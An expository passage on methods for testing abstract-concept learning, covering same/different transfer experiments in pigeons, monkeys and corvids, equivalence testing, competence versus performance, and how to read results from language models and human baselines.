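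Some animal researchers count only the first trial with each new item, because many transfer tests reward correct choices with food, and the animal can learn from that reward before the item appears again. Wright, Shyan and Jitsumori (1990), in *Auditory same/different concept learning by monkeys*, trained two rhesus monkeys with 38 sounds and then tested them with 138 new ones. The monkeys were right 78.8% of the time on first exposure to the new sounds, compared with 77.3% for the training sounds. First-trial scores matter less when there is no feedback, but they still show whether the learner had the answer from the start or settled on one during the test.

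### New items as good as old ones

The monkeys also met a stricter standard, on which Wright, Katz and colleagues based a long series of experiments. The researchers counted an animal as having fully learned the concept only when it did as well with new items as with the training items.

In *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)*, Goodman (2011) describes a 2006 study by Katz and Wright. A pigeon pecked a picture 20 times, and then a second picture and a white rectangle appeared below it. The correct choice was the lower picture if the two pictures matched and the rectangle if they differed. Training began with eight pictures, which make 8 matching pairs and 56 different ones. Once a bird had learned these, it took six test sessions, each with 90 familiar trials and 10 with new pictures. The researchers then repeatedly doubled the training set, up to 1,024 pictures,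 and tested the birds after almost every doubling.

After training with eight pictures, the pigeons scored 50% on new pairs. They may have been guessing, or they may have memorised the matching pairs. Half the training trials showed matching pairs, so each matching pair came up about six times per session, while each non-matching pair came up less than once. A bird could do well in training by learning the eight matching pairs and pecking the rectangle, the correct response to non-matching pairs, for everything else. With new pictures, it would get every non-matching pair right and every matching pair wrong, which also averages 50%. Separate scores for the two kinds of pair would distinguish guessing from memorisation.

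*Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* (Wright and Kelly, 2017) compares pigeons with other species that did the same task. The animals' scores on new pictures rose as the training set grew, and every species eventually matched its training scores, about 80–85% for the monkeys and pigeons.

| Species | New pictures after training with 8 | Training pictures needed to match the training score |
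|---|---|---|
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | 50% | 128 |
| Pigeons | 50% | 256 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 66% | 128 |
| Black-billed magpies | Better than monkeys and pigeons | 128 |

The result for magpies comes from *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* (2017). For nutcrackers, *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) found that each doubling of the set size added about the same number of points to the score on new pictures. Control pigeons that stayed on the original eight pictures didn't get better at new ones, so longer training alone can't explain the rise.

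Training pigeons and monkeys on picture sets of several sizes showed that the species differed in how many examples they needed to learn the relation. If the researchers had stopped at eight pictures, they would have concluded that neither species could learn it. The same design would suit tests of neural networks, whose transfer scores often come from a single training set.

Scores between chance and the training level are harder to interpret. If an animal scores 66% on new pairs, it may follow the relation on about a third of them and guess on the rest. A group average of 66% could also come from a mix of animals that have learned the relation and animals that haven't. Individual scores help separate these cases.

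The tester needs to set a minimum score on the training items, as well as requiring the score on new items to match the training score. Otherwise, a learner that scores 55% on both would pass.

### No significant difference is not equality

Goodman explains that researchers usually test whether scores on new and familiar items differ significantly. They call transfer partial if scores on new items are above chance but significantly below those on familiar items, and full if the difference isn't significant. But a difference may not be significant because it is small or because there were too few trials to detect it.

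Six test sessions give one bird 60 trials with new pictures and 540 with familiar ones. Suppose its true accuracy is 85% on familiar pairs and 75% on new ones. A standard significance test on that bird's results would miss the ten-point gap about half the time. With fewer sessions the gap would be even easier to miss, so an experimenter who ran a shorter test would be more likely to conclude that the bird had transferred fully. Averaging over several birds makes the gap easier to detect, but a shorter test would still favor a finding of full transfer.

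An equivalence test avoids this by requiring evidence that the scores are close. Before the experiment, the tester decides how large a drop would matter, say five points. The learner passes only if the data rule out a drop that large. If the bird scored exactly 85% with both old and new pictures, a one-sided 95% bound would still allow a drop of eight points. Ruling out a five-point drop with those scores would take more than 150 trials with new pictures, at the same ratio of old to new. To have an 80% chance of ruling it out when the true scores are equal, the tester would need about 350 trials with new pictures.

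Similar scores near 100% call for the same caution. In the experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, InternVL3-38B and Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 100% and 99% on clean images, but 92% and 86% after the strongest changes to colour and size. The clean images were too easy to show this difference.

### What a failure shows

A learner can have an ability but fail to show it because it can't perceive the items, misunderstands the task or gets distracted. Psychologists call this the distinction between competence and performance. A failed test measures performance, so the tester has to rule out these causes before drawing conclusions about competence.

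The trained relations are the first thing to check. *Naming of Stimuli in Equivalence Class Formation in Children* describes a child, Joe, who needed 1,035 trials to meet the training criterion in one condition. In the test that followed, he got both the derived and the trained relations wrong. Nobody can derive B to C from relations they no longer remember, so we can't tell much from this result about whether he could derive. *Comparing delayed matching to sample with three variations of the training‐IRAP* guards against this problem by placing short blocks of trained relations between the blocks of derived ones, with no feedback in either.

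A network that labels two slightly different rectangles "same" may have learned the relation but be unable to detect the difference. The tester can check this with a task that doesn't involve sameness, such as naming which of the two rectangles is on the screen. If the network can't do it, the rectangles are unsuitable for testing sameness.

A learner can also do worse on new items just because they are new. According to *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, pigeons tend to be wary of unfamiliar things, and their matching usually gets substantially worse at first when new stimuli appear. A tester could let the birds get used to the new pictures beforehand, without rewarding any choice between them. This conflicts with scoring only the first exposure, so results are worth reporting both with and without this step.

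Small changes in procedure can decide the outcome. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes matching experiments in which pigeons transferred as well as monkeys, provided the pigeons trained with three stimuli instead of two and pecked the sample 20 times instead of once. Either experiment alone could have suggested a difference between the species.

A second, easier test can show what a failing learner did learn. Wright's *Learning Strategies in Matching to Sample* describes experiments that checked whether pigeons had learned a separate rule for each picture, such as "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck". Three pictures make twelve possible displays. The pigeons trained on six, then took one test with the other six and another with new pictures. A bird that had learned a rule for each picture should pass the test with the other six displays and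 fail the one with new pictures. Birds that had pecked the sample once or not at all failed both tests, so they had apparently memorised whole displays. Birds that had pecked it 20 times passed both. One group fell in between, with some learning of each kind.

Error patterns help to separate a wrong rule from careless use of the right one. Suppose a learner follows the parity rule but misreads each link with probability e, taking "same" for "opposite" or the reverse. Two misreadings cancel out, so its accuracy on a chain of n links is

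(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2

A learner that misreads each link with probability e = 0.05 gets 90% of two-link chains and 80% of five-link chains right. With e = 0.2, it gets 68% and 54% right, so a learner that reads four links out of five correctly is close to chance on long chains. These errors lower its score equally on all chains of the same length. By contrast, a learner that answers "opposite" whenever it can gets all chains with one opposite right and all chains with two wrong.

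Unclear instructions are harder to detect, because the learner may be following a sensible rule that the tester didn't intend. Practice items with feedback can show whether it has understood the format. If a language model passes after a rewording that doesn't hint at the answers, the first wording was the problem. The tester should then check the new wording on fresh items, because trying many prompts and keeping the best one inflates the score.

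### Whether people should set the bar

A human score is useful for checking the test. If attentive adults often miss a question, it may be ambiguous or the answer key may be wrong. The human score is less suitable as a pass mark, because people make mistakes when they are tired or bored, and they may pass a same/opposite test by ruling out the other answers. A program that matches their average could make quite different errors, perhaps all on chains with two opposites.

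Human scores can also come from very few people. Stabinger and colleagues point out that the only officially published human error rate on ImageNet, a large image-classification test, came from one volunteer, who found it hard to keep track of the 1,000 categories and made errors on 5.1% of the images. A network that got its error rate down to 4.94% had therefore outperformed only that volunteer.

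Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) argue in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* that resemblance to people is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for competence. They studied how language models and people apply rules, such as a ban on dogs in a restaurant, when a rule's wording and purpose may conflict. On their account, a competent learner responds to differences that matter and ignores those that don't. Telling people to hurry gives them less time to think, but the same instruction doesn't restrict a model in that way. A model that ignores it behaves less like a person but is no less competent.

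Many runs of one model give a precise measurement of that model, but they can't stand in for many different learners. In their first experiment, Nunes and colleagues collected answers from 115 people and from 240 separate runs of each of four models. They adjusted the models' randomness settings to bring the spread of answers closer to that of people, but the answers of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o still varied about half as much as people's.

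In a same/opposite test, the relation determines the right answer, so a pass can be defined by how often the learner answers correctly. The tester decides what failure rate is acceptable for each kind of trial and reports human scores on the same trials for comparison.

### From results to conclusions

The table gives the strongest conclusion that each pattern of results supports. It assumes balanced trials with no feedback during the test.

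| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| Overall score significantly above chance | Something in the task influences the answers |
| Right with no opposites or one, wrong with two | The learner can combine some relations but not two opposites |
| Perfect on one stimulus network | The learner isn't guessing afresh on each trial, but may have made one lucky choice |
| Perfect on ten independent stimulus networks with two cues and two options | Luck is unlikely, but exclusion or another consistent shortcut remains possible |
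| No better than the associative benchmark | Stored pairs are enough to explain the score |
| Right on conflict trials for a particular shortcut | That shortcut can't explain those answers |
| No failures in 60 stimulus networks, with every kind of trial correct, a DIFFERENT cue and options that exclusion can't eliminate | The learner distinguishes opposition from difference and combines both relations in this format, with a failure rate below about 5% |
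| New physical items above chance but below training items | Some learning carries over, on some trials or in some learners |
| No significant difference between new and training items | Transfer may be full or partial, depending on how large a drop the test could have detected |
| New items within a margin fixed in advance, and high training scores | What the learner acquired works about as well on new items of this kind as on old ones |
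| Derived relations wrong, trained relations also wrong | Nothing about whether the learner can derive relations |
| Derived relations wrong, but trained relations, perception and instructions all check out | The learner didn't derive the relations under this procedure |
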